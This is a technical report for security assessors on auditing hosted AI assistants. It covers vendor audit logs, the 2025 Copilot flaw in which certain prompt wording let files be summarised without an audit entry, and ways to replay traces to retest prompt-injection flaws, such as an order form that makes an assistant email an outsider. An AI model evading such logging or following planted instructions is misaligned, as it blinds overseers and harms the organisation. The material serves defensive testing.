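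Even with several records, an assessor sometimes cannot tell whether a missing entry means that an event didn't happen. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describe a hypothetical firm that requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. Approvals are stored on a separate server. For one email, the server's log covers the whole period and contains no approval, so the agent broke the rule. For another, the remaining log contains no approval, but the firm lost the relevant hour in a storage migration. Reporting a violation would be a mistake because the approval may have been recorded in that hour.

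In the same case, the agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway lists four. The signature doesn't show why the fourth is missing from the log. The agent may have sent it outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway could settle the question in future by recording which program sent each message.

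Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can confirm from the agent's log alone that every email had approval. If the agent sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log, the log is identical to the one it would have written if it had never sent the email. Proving a violation is easier. A tester needs only one email that certainly came from the agent and a complete approval log that does not cover it, even if many other records are missing.

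## Vendor audit logs for hosted enterprise assistants

A company that rents its assistant from a vendor usually cannot inspect the tracing code or the trace store, because the vendor runs both. The company's assessor usually gets an audit log of selected events instead, such as sign-ins, questions and file reads. Vendors differ widely in which events they record. A flaw in Microsoft's log, made public in 2025, showed that even events a vendor says it records can be missing.

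### What the four vendors record

The table compares Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Google's Gemini in Workspace and Claude Enterprise. "No field" means the documented records have no place for the item.

| | Copilot | ChatGPT Enterprise | Gemini | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Identifiers only; the text is in separate tools | Full text | No field | Full text |
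| Files accessed | Name, address and sensitivity label | Items that connected apps returned | No field, but the Drive log lists each file | Uploaded files, and text that tools returned |
| Tools or connectors | Plugin name and version | Requests to connected apps and their responses | Type of action only | Tool calls and results, shortened if long |
| Identities | User; agent name and version | User or agent; app | User, network and device | User; network address and client program |
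| Delay | Measure it with a test request | Minutes | Measure it with a test request | About a minute for events, minutes for transcripts |
| Retention | Depends on the customer's audit plan | Up to 30 days | Up to 180 days | Six years for events; content varies |
| Licence | Microsoft's standard audit plan | Enterprise or Edu | Search tools depend on the Workspace edition | Enterprise |
| Assembled prompt | No field | No field | No field | Left out |
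| Chunks considered | No field | No field | No field | No field |
| Permission checks | Partial: policies that blocked or restricted access | No field | No field | No field |

If the sales assistant were Copilot, the question about the discount might leave a record like this:

```text
Operation           CopilotInteraction
UserId              employee@company.example
Messages            1001 (prompt), 1002 (response)
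AccessedResources   OrderForm.docx     Read   success   XPIADetected: true
                    LegalReview.docx   Read   success   XPIADetected: false
```

The tester can look up who has permission to open LegalReview.docx, the source of d4, and report an access-control failure if the employee does not. An XPIADetected value of "true" is also a lead, because it means Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in that file. But the record does not show which passage Copilot read or what it told the employee.

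The list of resources in a Copilot audit record may not show whether a file reached the model. Microsoft now defines the list as the resources that Copilot "accessed", while its older *Copilot interaction events overview* describes files that Copilot "used" to respond. If a search returned a file and a filter then removed it, the file could count as "accessed" but not "used". In a sample record on the older page, the list is empty although the user had a Word document open. The document appears in a different field, Contexts, so a tester should search both.

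To read the prompts and responses, the assessor needs access to other Microsoft tools, such as the activity explorer, which Microsoft says shows them only with the right permissions and policies. Microsoft also warns on a training page that the log does not support Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. This gap is worth checking with a test meeting, because Microsoft's current documentation contradicts another claim on that page, that the log omits changes to Copilot's settings.

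ChatGPT Enterprise has the most useful record of retrieval. According to Elastic, which makes software for collecting these logs, the application log records each request to a connected app, along with the user, the conversation and any items returned. This resembles a retrieval span, but covers only connected apps. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* says that only a workspace owner can grant permission to read conversation messages, so the assessor should request this permission before the test begins.

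Gemini's own log has the least detail of the four. The schema in Google's *Gemini in Workspace Apps Activity Events* has fields for the action, such as "summarize_file", and the application, but none for the file or the prompt. File names are in other logs. Google (2024) announced an "item content accessed" event in the Drive log for each file that Gemini reads for a user, and Google (2025) added a similar event for Gmail messages. The tester has to match these events to the Gemini log by user and time. Google is still adding missing logs. It introduced logs for Gemini Notebook, for example, only in 2026 (*Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console*).

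The audit log that a Claude Enterprise administrator can download covers the last 180 days and, according to Anthropic, contains identifiers for chats but not their titles or content. The text comes from a separate service, the Compliance API. An assessor who needs the text but asks a client for "the audit logs" could easily receive only the administrator's download.

Through the Compliance API, the assessor can get transcripts of sessions in products such as Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, each tool input and each piece of text in a tool's result is cut to 10,000 bytes by default, so the assessor should request the longer version, which allows about 1 MiB. Project instruction files appear as ordinary user messages, and the text of skills can too, so the assessor could mistake somebody else's instructions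 for the employee's.

Some sessions have no transcript, including Claude Code sessions that run through another company's cloud platform or use a key from Anthropic's developer console. Customers can also have Cowork and Claude Code send OpenTelemetry records to their own collector. Anthropic says that current versions of Cowork send only metadata by default and that an administrator can choose to include prompts, responses and tool inputs. An assessor who wants something closer to a trace should ask for that content to be included before the test.

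### Why vendors withhold fuller traces

None of the four logs contains the prompt as the model received it, the chunks that the search rejected, or the permission check behind each successful read. Copilot's record comes closest on permissions. It can include the policy that blocked a file, but it has no field for the rule that allowed access, which the tester would want to see for the legal document.

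Vendors rarely explain these omissions. Anthropic's page on transcripts says that they leave out the system prompt, tool definitions and MCP configuration, among other things, but gives no reason. It says the transcripts are meant for legal discovery and preventing data leaks. A lawyer preparing a case needs to know what an employee asked and how the assistant responded, and has little use for a list of rejected chunks.

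Vendors probably also leave complete prompts out of audit logs to keep their instructions to the model secret. Those instructions are commercially valuable, and an attacker who read them could look for wording that gets around them. Logging complete prompts would also expose passages from restricted documents to everyone with access to the log, and would take up a lot of storage.

These reasons are strong for the vendor's own instructions but much weaker for the customer's documents. A vendor could list the identifiers of the documents it considered and the result of each permission check without revealing its instructions. Anthropic already separates the two to some extent by replacing the system prompt with a marker and returning the rest of the conversation. Sensitivity has not stopped it from sharing text either, since its transcripts include any passwords and personal data that users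 or tools put into the conversation.

At least one vendor of a hosted agent provides audit logs in the same format as ordinary traces. Manus' *Record format* describes audit events that the customer can receive as OpenTelemetry records, with names from the GenAI conventions. A customer could search these records alongside traces from its own applications, but records that use these names do not necessarily include the prompt.

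An assessor is more likely to get a fuller record by making a narrow request. Document identifiers and permission results, limited to the test accounts and the days of the test, would answer most questions about retrieval and require little work from the vendor.

### The Copilot audit-log flaw

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, was trying to trigger entries in Microsoft's audit log to test a feature his company was building. Copilot normally leaves an entry when it summarises a file. Korman noticed that it sometimes returned a summary without leaving one, then found he could cause this at will by changing how he asked. Korman's account for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, says the method worked on any file, including files he had not previously opened through Copilot.

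Korman's complaint was about the missing record. He does not claim that Copilot opened files its user had no right to read, although some coverage describes the problem as unauthorised access. The flaw still mattered for security because an employee about to join a competitor could have had Copilot summarise confidential files without the audit log showing it. The gap could also occur by accident, so a company's log could be incomplete even if nobody had tried to evade it.

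Reports also differ on what the log contained. Korman calls the log "empty", while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. An investigator who found an entry without a file would at least know that the employee had used Copilot at that time, but one who found no entry would have nothing to follow up.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. His account of what followed is critical of the company:

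| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | Microsoft changes the report's status to "reproducing" |
| 10 July | Korman finds that Copilot's behaviour has already changed, although the status has not |
| 2 August | Microsoft says that it will release the full fix on 17 August and that Korman may publish from 18 August |
| 14 August | Microsoft tells Korman on a call that it has no plans to disclose the flaw |

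Korman asked when Microsoft would assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. Microsoft replied that it gives these numbers to fixes "when customers need to take action", and customers did not have to install this one. When Korman objected that this was not the company's published policy, Microsoft said it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that the policy allows Microsoft to withhold a number for that reason, but disagrees with the policy.

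Microsoft's argument makes sense for the software, which it could repair without customers' help, but not for the logs. The fix could not restore entries that Copilot had never written. Customers who had relied on those logs in an investigation, or to meet a legal duty, needed to reconsider their conclusions, which they could do only if they knew about the flaw. Microsoft seems to have added little in public at the time. The Register called the company "mum" in the headline of a 21 August article, which is listed in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*.

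The gap may have lasted much longer than six weeks. In an update to his post, Korman says Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* dates that disclosure to the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 and says Bargury used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. If Korman and Bargury found the same flaw, Copilot's log was unreliable for at least a year after Microsoft could have known about it.

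Nearly everything known about the case comes from Korman. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1218*, is based only on his post and is worded cautiously for that reason. Microsoft's decision to rate and fix the flaw, which Korman also reports, supports his central claim but does not show how many log entries were missing or whether anyone exploited the gap.

An assessor could treat an entry naming a file in this log as good evidence that Copilot had read the file for that user, but could not conclude from a missing entry that the file was unread, because Copilot could read a file without logging it.

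A log entry proves only what the software did. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that an event such as "claude_chat_viewed" means an app loaded the chat, which can happen in the background, not that a person looked at it. The log also records some of Anthropic's own processes under the affected user's name.

### What an assessor can still test

An assessor who cannot see inside the assistant can still control what goes into it. For a hosted version of the sales assistant, the tester writes two files, each with an invented fact found nowhere else, such as a discount for a customer that does not exist. One test account may open the first file but not the second. The tester asks about both from that account, notes the times, and waits for the log to catch up. Each answer then has two observable parts:

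| Reply contains the invented fact | Assistant's log names the file | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The assistant read the file and recorded it |
| Yes | No | The assistant read the file and the log missed it |
| No | Yes | The assistant read the file, but may not have passed it to the model |
| No | No | No conclusion |

For the second file, a "yes" in the first column is an access-control failure, whatever the log contains. For the first file, the second row is the pattern Korman found. A Copilot customer could have discovered the flaw this way without Microsoft's help, but only with the right wording in the prompt.

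Copilot's log entries went missing when the user asked in a particular way, not at random, so sixty identical control requests could all have left correct entries without revealing the gap. The tester should therefore vary the phrasing, answer format, file type and application used. The tester should also repeat the controls on each day of the test, because a vendor can change a hosted service without notice, as Microsoft apparently did between 7 and 10 July.

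The file store's own log is a third source of evidence, but its value depends on the product. With Gemini, every file the assistant reads should also produce an event in the Drive log, so a marked file that appears in the reply but not in that log is a finding. Microsoft designed its records differently. Korman notes that when Copilot reads a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the read is logged as a Copilot interaction instead of the usual "FileAccessed" event. He considers this correct because the user did not open the file directly. The absence of a "FileAccessed" event is therefore normal, and an investigator who searches only for that event will miss every file Copilot read.

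Comparing the assistant's log with the data source's log is most informative when different companies write them, for instance when ChatGPT reads from a customer's Google Drive, because a fault in OpenAI's log is then unlikely to affect Google's. The Drive entry may name only the connector and the account that authorised it, so the tester should use an account that nobody else uses during the test.

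Before reporting a gap in a vendor's logs, the tester has to rule out faults in how the client collects them. Many companies copy vendor logs into a central system at regular intervals. Anthropic warns that if each request starts exactly where the last one ended, a session can be permanently missing from the copy, because its final activity may not have been searchable yet when the earlier request ran. Overlapping the requests by a few minutes avoids this. Services also differ in how they handle a late start to recording. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, the event log begins when the customer first enables the Compliance API, and Anthropic does not fill in earlier activity.

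Content may also be missing because a user deleted it, which can be innocent or suspicious. When a user deletes a Claude chat, its messages disappear, but Anthropic's *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* says that the chat stays in the list with the time of deletion, so an investigator can still see that a conversation existed. OpenAI's newer logs are files that do not change once written, according to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024), which gives an assessor a better chance of recovering the text within the 30 days.

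When an agent runs on an employee's computer, assessors need logs from the machine as well as the vendor's log. Anthropic describes its local transcripts as a record of what Claude was asked to do and what it returned, not what happened on the device.

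## Replaying a trace to reproduce and retest a vulnerability

Suppose a tester reports that text in a customer's order form made an AI sales assistant email an outsider. The developers have to reproduce the failure, change the application and show that the change worked. Asking the same question again is not a reliable test, because the model's behaviour varies and the documents it reads may have changed. With a trace, the tester can keep some recorded steps fixed and rerun only the rest.

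### Three kinds of replay

| Replay | Taken from the trace | Runs again | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input replay | The user's question | Search, model, application code and tools | Whether the attack works on the application as it is today |
| Model replay | The question, the retrieved text and the tool results | The model | Whether this model still follows the planted text |
| Code replay | The model's responses | The application code, including its permission checks | Whether the application stops the recorded tool call |

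Model replay is also useful before an upgrade. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes running a batch of past investigations through the new model with the old tool outputs, then comparing its conclusions with the earlier ones.

A replay can test a repair only if the repaired part runs again. Suppose the developers add a permission filter to the search to stop the leak of d4, the legal department's chunk. A model replay won't test the filter, because it gives the model the old list of chunks, which still includes d4. The tester needs an input replay, which runs the search again. For the email, an input replay can make an untested repair look successful. If no email goes out, the model may have ignored the order form this time and never triggered the new permission check. A code replay makes the check run by giving the application the recorded request for send_email.

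Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, compared replays that run the repaired part with replays that do not. They recorded six failures of small agents. In one, a customer asked for a trade of about $1,000, and the agent read the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. Each failure had a faulty tool, a repaired tool and a harmless edit.

Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's replay tool, reused the first recorded model response and ran the current tool code. In all six cases, the faulty version failed and the other two versions passed. When every step came from the record, all three versions failed every time, because the replay returned the old unsafe result without running the tool. The model responses were simulated, and Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together, so the perfect score doesn't predict how many real faults the method would catch.

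### Structural testing at BMW

Kohl and colleagues combine traces with two devices from ordinary software testing. A mock stands in for the model and returns responses that the developer wrote in advance. An assertion states what the trace must contain and fails the test if it is missing. One test of the BMW driver assistant works like this:

1. The mock offers to diagnose the vehicle.
2. The driver agrees. The mock requests the vehicle's status and the customer's details, then replies that everything is fine.
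3. The driver asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model takes over from the mock.
4. Assertions check the trace for the status lookup, a search for free appointments, and a booking with the expected appointment number and reason.

The mock brings the conversation to the same point each time, so the developers can test how the real model handles the booking without relying on it to reach that point by itself. The project's tests covered 96% of the agent's code, counting both statements and branches. This figure measures coverage of the software around the model, not how many of the model's possible choices the tests reached.

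In the second case study, an agent helps engineers find the cause of cloud outages. The developers mock the tools and let the real model run, as in a model replay. The mock tools return data about a scripted fault, such as a missing firewall rule, and the test checks whether the agent identifies it. The developers therefore don't have to build a broken cloud account for every fault. Another test checks the order of the spans. The agent must look up the system's architecture before it reads the logs, because many cloud services produce similar errors.

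Kohl and colleagues also suggest turning a customer's complaint into a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Suppose the sales assistant's developers add a rule that the employee must approve any email to an outside address. The test could be a code replay:

```text
model     = mock that returns the recorded response,
            including the request for send_email
mail tool = stub that stores messages and sends nothing
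run the application code without giving approval
assert: the decision on send_email is "deny"
assert: the stub holds no message
```

The tester should run it on the old version first. If it passes there, it does not test the flaw.

### What a faithful replay needs

Two settings in the table below control randomness. The temperature determines how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and the seed is a number from which the software generates its random choices. The right-hand column is based on OpenTelemetry's conventions for model calls and its list of GenAI attributes.

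| Needed for the replay | Standard GenAI fields |
|---|---|
| Model version | Recommended |
| Temperature and similar settings | Recommended; the seed only if the request included one |
| System prompt, messages and tool definitions | Opt-in |
| State of the search index | An identifier for the document store, but no version |
| Permissions at the time | No field |
| Date and time that the tools used | Only the times of the spans |
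| The provider's hardware and serving software | No field |

An unfixed flaw can look fixed if the application's data or permissions have changed since the original test. An input replay will not retrieve the order form if someone has deleted it from the index, and the email will fail for a reason unrelated to the repair if the employee's access to the mailbox has expired. The tester should therefore save a copy of the index and the permissions during the original test and, if the developers can arrange it, set the application's clock to the recorded time for the replay.

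*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) sets out twelve requirements for records that could show which step caused an outcome. By this standard, most tracing systems record enough to put the steps in order but not enough to rerun one step with everything else unchanged. To allow this, they would also need to record the outside data each tool read, when it was read, and the source of randomness behind each model choice. Developers have to record the randomness from the start because nobody can reconstruct it later. Mahale has not tried the requirements on a live system.

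Full content capture provides part of what a replay needs. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a public collection of 241,674 model calls, stored as OpenTelemetry spans with all messages, tool definitions and settings. Anyone can resend these calls word for word, which is enough to rerun the model on a recorded prompt but not to restore the index or permissions that produced the prompt. When several agents work at once, the record must also include the order of events. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) stores this order separately because the same workflow can allow several orders.

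Even a careful copy of a test environment can omit information that affects the replay. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of an environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state five times and continued each copy with a fixed program instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 states matched the original run.

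Agreement between replays is therefore weak evidence that they reproduce the original run faithfully. The tester should replay the unfixed version and compare it with the original trace step by step. In this experiment the final outcome was the same in every run, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem.

### Stubs for tools that act on the world

Thirty input replays of the sales assistant could send the customer thirty emails. A replay that calls a payment or deletion tool could do more damage than the original incident. The tester therefore replaces these tools with stubs, which accept a call and return a plausible result without performing the action.

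Mahale proposes that developers label every tool as harmless to run, safe to repeat, reversible or unsafe. A replay would block calls to unsafe tools and record each blocked call, because silently substituting something else could distort the result.

The stub has to sit behind the permission check. If it intercepts the request earlier, the check never runs and the retest cannot show whether the check works. The stub also needs a suitable result to return for calls that are not in the trace. For example, a recorded result of "sent" fits the recorded email, but if the model now looks up a contact instead, no recorded result fits. Chronicle stops with an error when a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it does not detect changes in the order of the steps.

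A stub cannot show how the real mail service would respond, so the tester finishes with a live run that uses a mailbox they control.

### How many runs a retest needs

Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model choose its most likely token every time, but hosted models' responses still vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each prompt ten times at this setting. The responses matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, but in only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that some current models do not accept a temperature setting at all. A tester should replay the attack with the settings real users get and count how often it works.

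If an attack works in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is:

```text
chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n

n needed for 95% = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up
p = 0.20:   ln(0.05) / ln(0.80) = 13.4, so 14 runs
```

An attack that works 20% of the time needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer who tries it five times and sees nothing has learned little, because all five attempts will fail 33% of the time (0.8^5).

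After a fix, the tester asks how high the true rate could still be if every run was clean:

```text
upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
n = 30:   1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095
```

| Runs without a successful attack | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thirty clean runs are good evidence that the fix helped, but not that the attack no longer works. If the attack still succeeded 20% of the time, only about one in 800 sets of 30 runs would be clean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 50 to 100 runs for adversarial tests, but even 100 clean runs are compatible with a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

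ChainFuzzer's findings are easier to retest, because its repaired requests already lead the agent through the same tools reliably.

### When runs are not independent

The formulas assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. A fixed seed can break the independence. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time repeats its output exactly when the seed is fixed, so thirty such runs count as one result. A cache that returns stored responses also makes runs repeat. If each block of ten runs is identical, thirty runs contain only three independent results, and the upper limit rises from 9.5% to 63%.

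Runs can also affect one another. If the assistant saves a note during one run and reads it in the next, the second run starts from a different state. The tester should clear the memory and start a new conversation for each run.

The chance of success can also change between the original test and the retest. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after changes, halves the number of live runs by reusing stored traces of the old version and running only the new one. This is risky with a hosted model because the provider may update it between the two tests, and the developers could then credit their fix with an improvement that came from the update. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists silent model updates among the causes of variation, and deals with them by running both methods under comparison on the same day and fixing the model version where the provider allows it. Running the old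 application again on the day of the retest avoids the problem.

### Removing the suspected text

Repeated runs can also show whether the order form caused the email, which the trace alone did not. The tester prepares two versions of the recorded prompt, one unchanged and one with a harmless sentence in place of the instruction in d2, the chunk from the order form. The tester then runs the model 30 times on each version and counts the requests to email the customer.

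Suppose the original prompt produces six requests and the altered one produces none. If the instruction made no difference, each of the six would have been equally likely to fall in either group. The chance that all six would fall in the original group is:

```text
C(30,6) / C(60,6) ≈ 0.012
```

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. A chance of 1.2% is fairly strong evidence that the instruction contributed to the call. With only ten runs of each prompt and two requests in the original group, the chance would be 24%, which is too high to support a finding.

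If the tester deletes all of d2, the model may skip the email because it lacks the order details. *AttriGuard* (2026) therefore tries to remove the text's power to steer the model while keeping its facts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) offers a useful pattern for the replacement text. In its attack, a message marked as important demands a bank transfer. The harmless version has the same sender, markings and opening lines, but only reports that a meeting has moved. A tester who uses such a look-alike can rule out the unusual format as the cause of the model's behavior.

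*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned this comparison into a live defence. Whenever a tool returns text, AgentSentry saves the state, cuts suspected instructions from the stored result and prompts the model again for its next action, without running any tools. If the model no longer proposes the same call, and a second check also finds instructions in the text, AgentSentry continues from the cleaned text. No attack succeeded in its main tests, and it intervened in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks. Those tests used one rerun per version of the prompt, which may be enough to decide whether to hold back a call but is not enough to support a written finding.

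AgentSentry counts a call as changed if any argument differs. That would be too strict for the sales assistant, because the model may word each email differently. Before the first run, the tester should set a fixed rule that any email to the customer's address counts. If another model judged the results, its variation would affect the rates.

*MELON* (2025) reverses the test by keeping the untrusted text and replacing the user's task with a neutral one. If the model still outputs the same email request, the untrusted text probably caused it.

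Comparing two sets of reruns is safer than comparing one set with the original run. When the model reruns from an early step, it also makes every later decision again, so the outcome can change even if the early step had no influence. Mahale shows this with a constructed four-step chain, in which a step unconnected to the outcome has exactly the same measured effect as the decisive retrieval when all later steps are rerun.

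An unchanged rate also does not rule out the suspected text as a cause. Another chunk may contain the same instruction, or effects can cancel out. In Mahale's example, they cancel in about one run in ten, so the decisive step has a measured effect of zero even with the later randomness held fixed.

### A fixed flaw or a blocked example

Developers can make a recorded attack fail without fixing the flaw, for instance by blocking the address buyer@customer.example or telling the model to ignore order forms. An attack that uses a new address or a reworded instruction may still succeed.

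Chawla and Koul's results show how little one recording covers. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing ">" with "≥", to see which ones their tests would detect. The tests detected 51 and missed 141. Of those 141, 110 were undetectable by any test built from the recordings, because they didn't change the result for the recorded input. None of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, so the tests did guard against the original incident. But a check that correctly blocks a $190,000 trade may still apply the wrong limit to a $2,000 one.

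A retest of the email flaw should therefore include variants:

| Test | Result if the developers fixed the flaw | Result if they blocked only the example |
|---|---|---|
| Code replay of the recorded call | The decision changes from "allow" to "deny" | The same, or no decision because a filter removed the address |
| The same call with other outside addresses | "Deny" | "Allow" |
| Other tools that can send text outside, such as calendar invitations | "Deny" without approval | "Allow" |
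| Reworded instructions in other documents | No email leaves, even when the model requests one | Some emails leave |
| An email that the employee has approved | "Allow", and the stub receives it | Depends on the address |

The permission decision is the most important result because it does not depend on how the model happens to respond in a particular run. When the tester holds the model's response fixed, a deterministic check gives the same result each time, so the tester needs only one run per variant and can test more variants. A guardrail that uses a model to evaluate the call still needs repeated runs.

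The test for the d4 leak also needs variants. The tester uses accounts with different rights to ask about several restricted documents, and checks that each forbidden chunk is missing from the prompt and each permitted chunk is still included. A fix that removes only d4 from the index would pass the original test but leave every other legal document exposed.

The last row of the table is there to catch a fix that blocks too much. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns that a change can repair one sequence of steps and disrupt another, so the developers should also run their ordinary tests. They should save the attack and its variants, along with the model version and tool permissions used, and rerun them whenever the model version or permissions change.

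## Privacy and the assessor's access to traces

A faithful replay requires the prompts, documents and tool arguments from the original run. These are also the parts of a trace that a company has most reason to keep from an outside assessor. Most ways of protecting them remove some of the evidence the assessor needs.

### What a trace brings together

An ordinary web log might show that an employee contacted the sales assistant at 11:00 and got a reply. With content capture on, the trace of that request contains the employee's question, the developer's system prompt, text from the legal department's document and the buyer's email address. The company normally keeps these in separate systems with separate permissions, but anyone who can open the trace can read them all. The buyer has never used the assistant and probably does not know the trace exists.

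Tool arguments can also contain passwords or access tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Handling sensitive data* lists credentials and session tokens among its examples of sensitive data, and warns that OpenTelemetry cannot determine by itself which data is sensitive in a given application.

A trace can contain more private data than the user saw, because content capture can also copy the messages between agents. Many of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues found were in such messages.

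Traces can also reveal trade secrets. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) studied agents that used private files of formulas, thresholds and scripts for 75 specialised tasks. Other agents given only the traces gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the improvement that the files provided. RedAct's method replaces the secret details in traces with general descriptions, and the rewritten traces gave other agents no benefit.

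An assessor should be wary of traces treated with RedAct, because a threshold kept secret might be the payment limit that the assessor needs to check. RedAct can also add watermarks, which are harmless steps that the agent never performed, to help the owner detect copying. The assessor should ask for a copy without these steps.

Tool calls can identify the model behind an agent. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) asked agents to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool's input. Models made different mistakes, the tool rejected the malformed calls, and the models tried again. From the errors and the order of the repairs, AgentTrace picked the right model out of six in 96.0% of trials with 50 strings and 92.8% with ten. Five of the six models had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o.

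Deleting the model's name from a trace may therefore not hide the model's identity from an assessor who can send such strings and read the resulting tool calls. However, the method needs a list of candidate models, and the experiment used older models with identical software around them. An assessor who can only read existing traces would probably learn less.

### Data protection and record-keeping duties

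Two European laws affect how much trace data a company may record and how long it may keep it. One, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, 2016), covers personal data, such as a buyer's address. Its purpose limitation principle requires companies to collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not use it in ways incompatible with them. A company that recorded traces to find slow responses has to consider whether a security assessment is compatible with that purpose.

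Data minimisation limits how much personal data an assessor should see in traces. According to the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, a company must process only the personal data necessary for its purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission sets a stricter test in its *Principles of Data Protection*: a company should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should store it no longer than strictly necessary. If invented customer records would reveal the same flaw, giving an assessor real ones is hard to justify.

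The EU AI Act requires more recording, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The sales assistant probably isn't one, but an assistant that screens job applicants normally would be. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

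Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Most systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

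The laws conflict on retention because one requires logs to be kept for at least six months and the other requires retention to be as short as possible. The exception for data protection law reduces the conflict but does not specify when a shorter period is allowed. The laws also differ on content, since a fuller log makes a system easier to monitor but contains more personal data.

A company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping records of events longer than their content. Article 12 specifies log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include, for example, the input data that led to a match. For other systems, a company could plausibly keep the times, tool names and permission decisions for six months and delete the prompts much sooner. That would be good for privacy, but an assessor who arrived in the third month would find no prompts.

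Official advice may settle some of this. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Act's new dates became law.

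### What each protection removes

| Protection | What the tester can still establish | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|
| Content capture off | Which steps ran, and when | The prompt, the retrieved text and the tool arguments |
| Pattern-based redaction, which replaces anything that looks like an email address or account number | The wording around the removed values | Whether two removed values were the same |
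| Hashing | Whether two values were identical | What the values were |
| Short previews | How a text begins | Everything after the cut, including any instruction planted there |
| Content in a separate store | Everything, with access to both stores | None, unless the link between the stores breaks |
| Short retention | Everything, until the deletion date | Early turns of a slow attack, and the original run needed for a retest |

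Storing content separately from timings preserves the most evidence and lets the company set different permissions for each. An assessor could then have access to the timings for all requests but the content for test accounts only.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing tool that can store a preview and a SHA-256 hash of each prompt, each tool call's arguments and each message between agents. A reader can get some idea of the content from the preview and compare hashes to check whether the full text was the same in two places.

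The tool is meant for debugging, and its previews protect private data poorly. A preview of an email's opening words often includes the recipient's name, but it can miss an injected instruction that comes much later in the message.

### Two emails with hashed recipients

Suppose the sales assistant's developers hash the recipient and the body of each email separately. Two tool calls might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

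```text
call 1   send_email   to_hash: 7c1e...   body_hash: 03ab...
call 2   send_email   to_hash: 7c1e...   body_hash: d95f...
```

The matching hashes prove, for practical purposes, that both emails went to the same address. If call 1 came from a run with the planted order form and call 2 came from an unrelated question a day later, the tester has good reason to look for an instruction saved in memory. But the tester cannot tell whether there was a leak without knowing whether the address belongs to a colleague or a customer, and the hashes don't show that.

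If two calls have the same recipients but different message bodies, a single hash of all the arguments, such as the one Seyedghorban and colleagues use, would not show that the recipients matched. The tester should ask for a separate hash of each argument.

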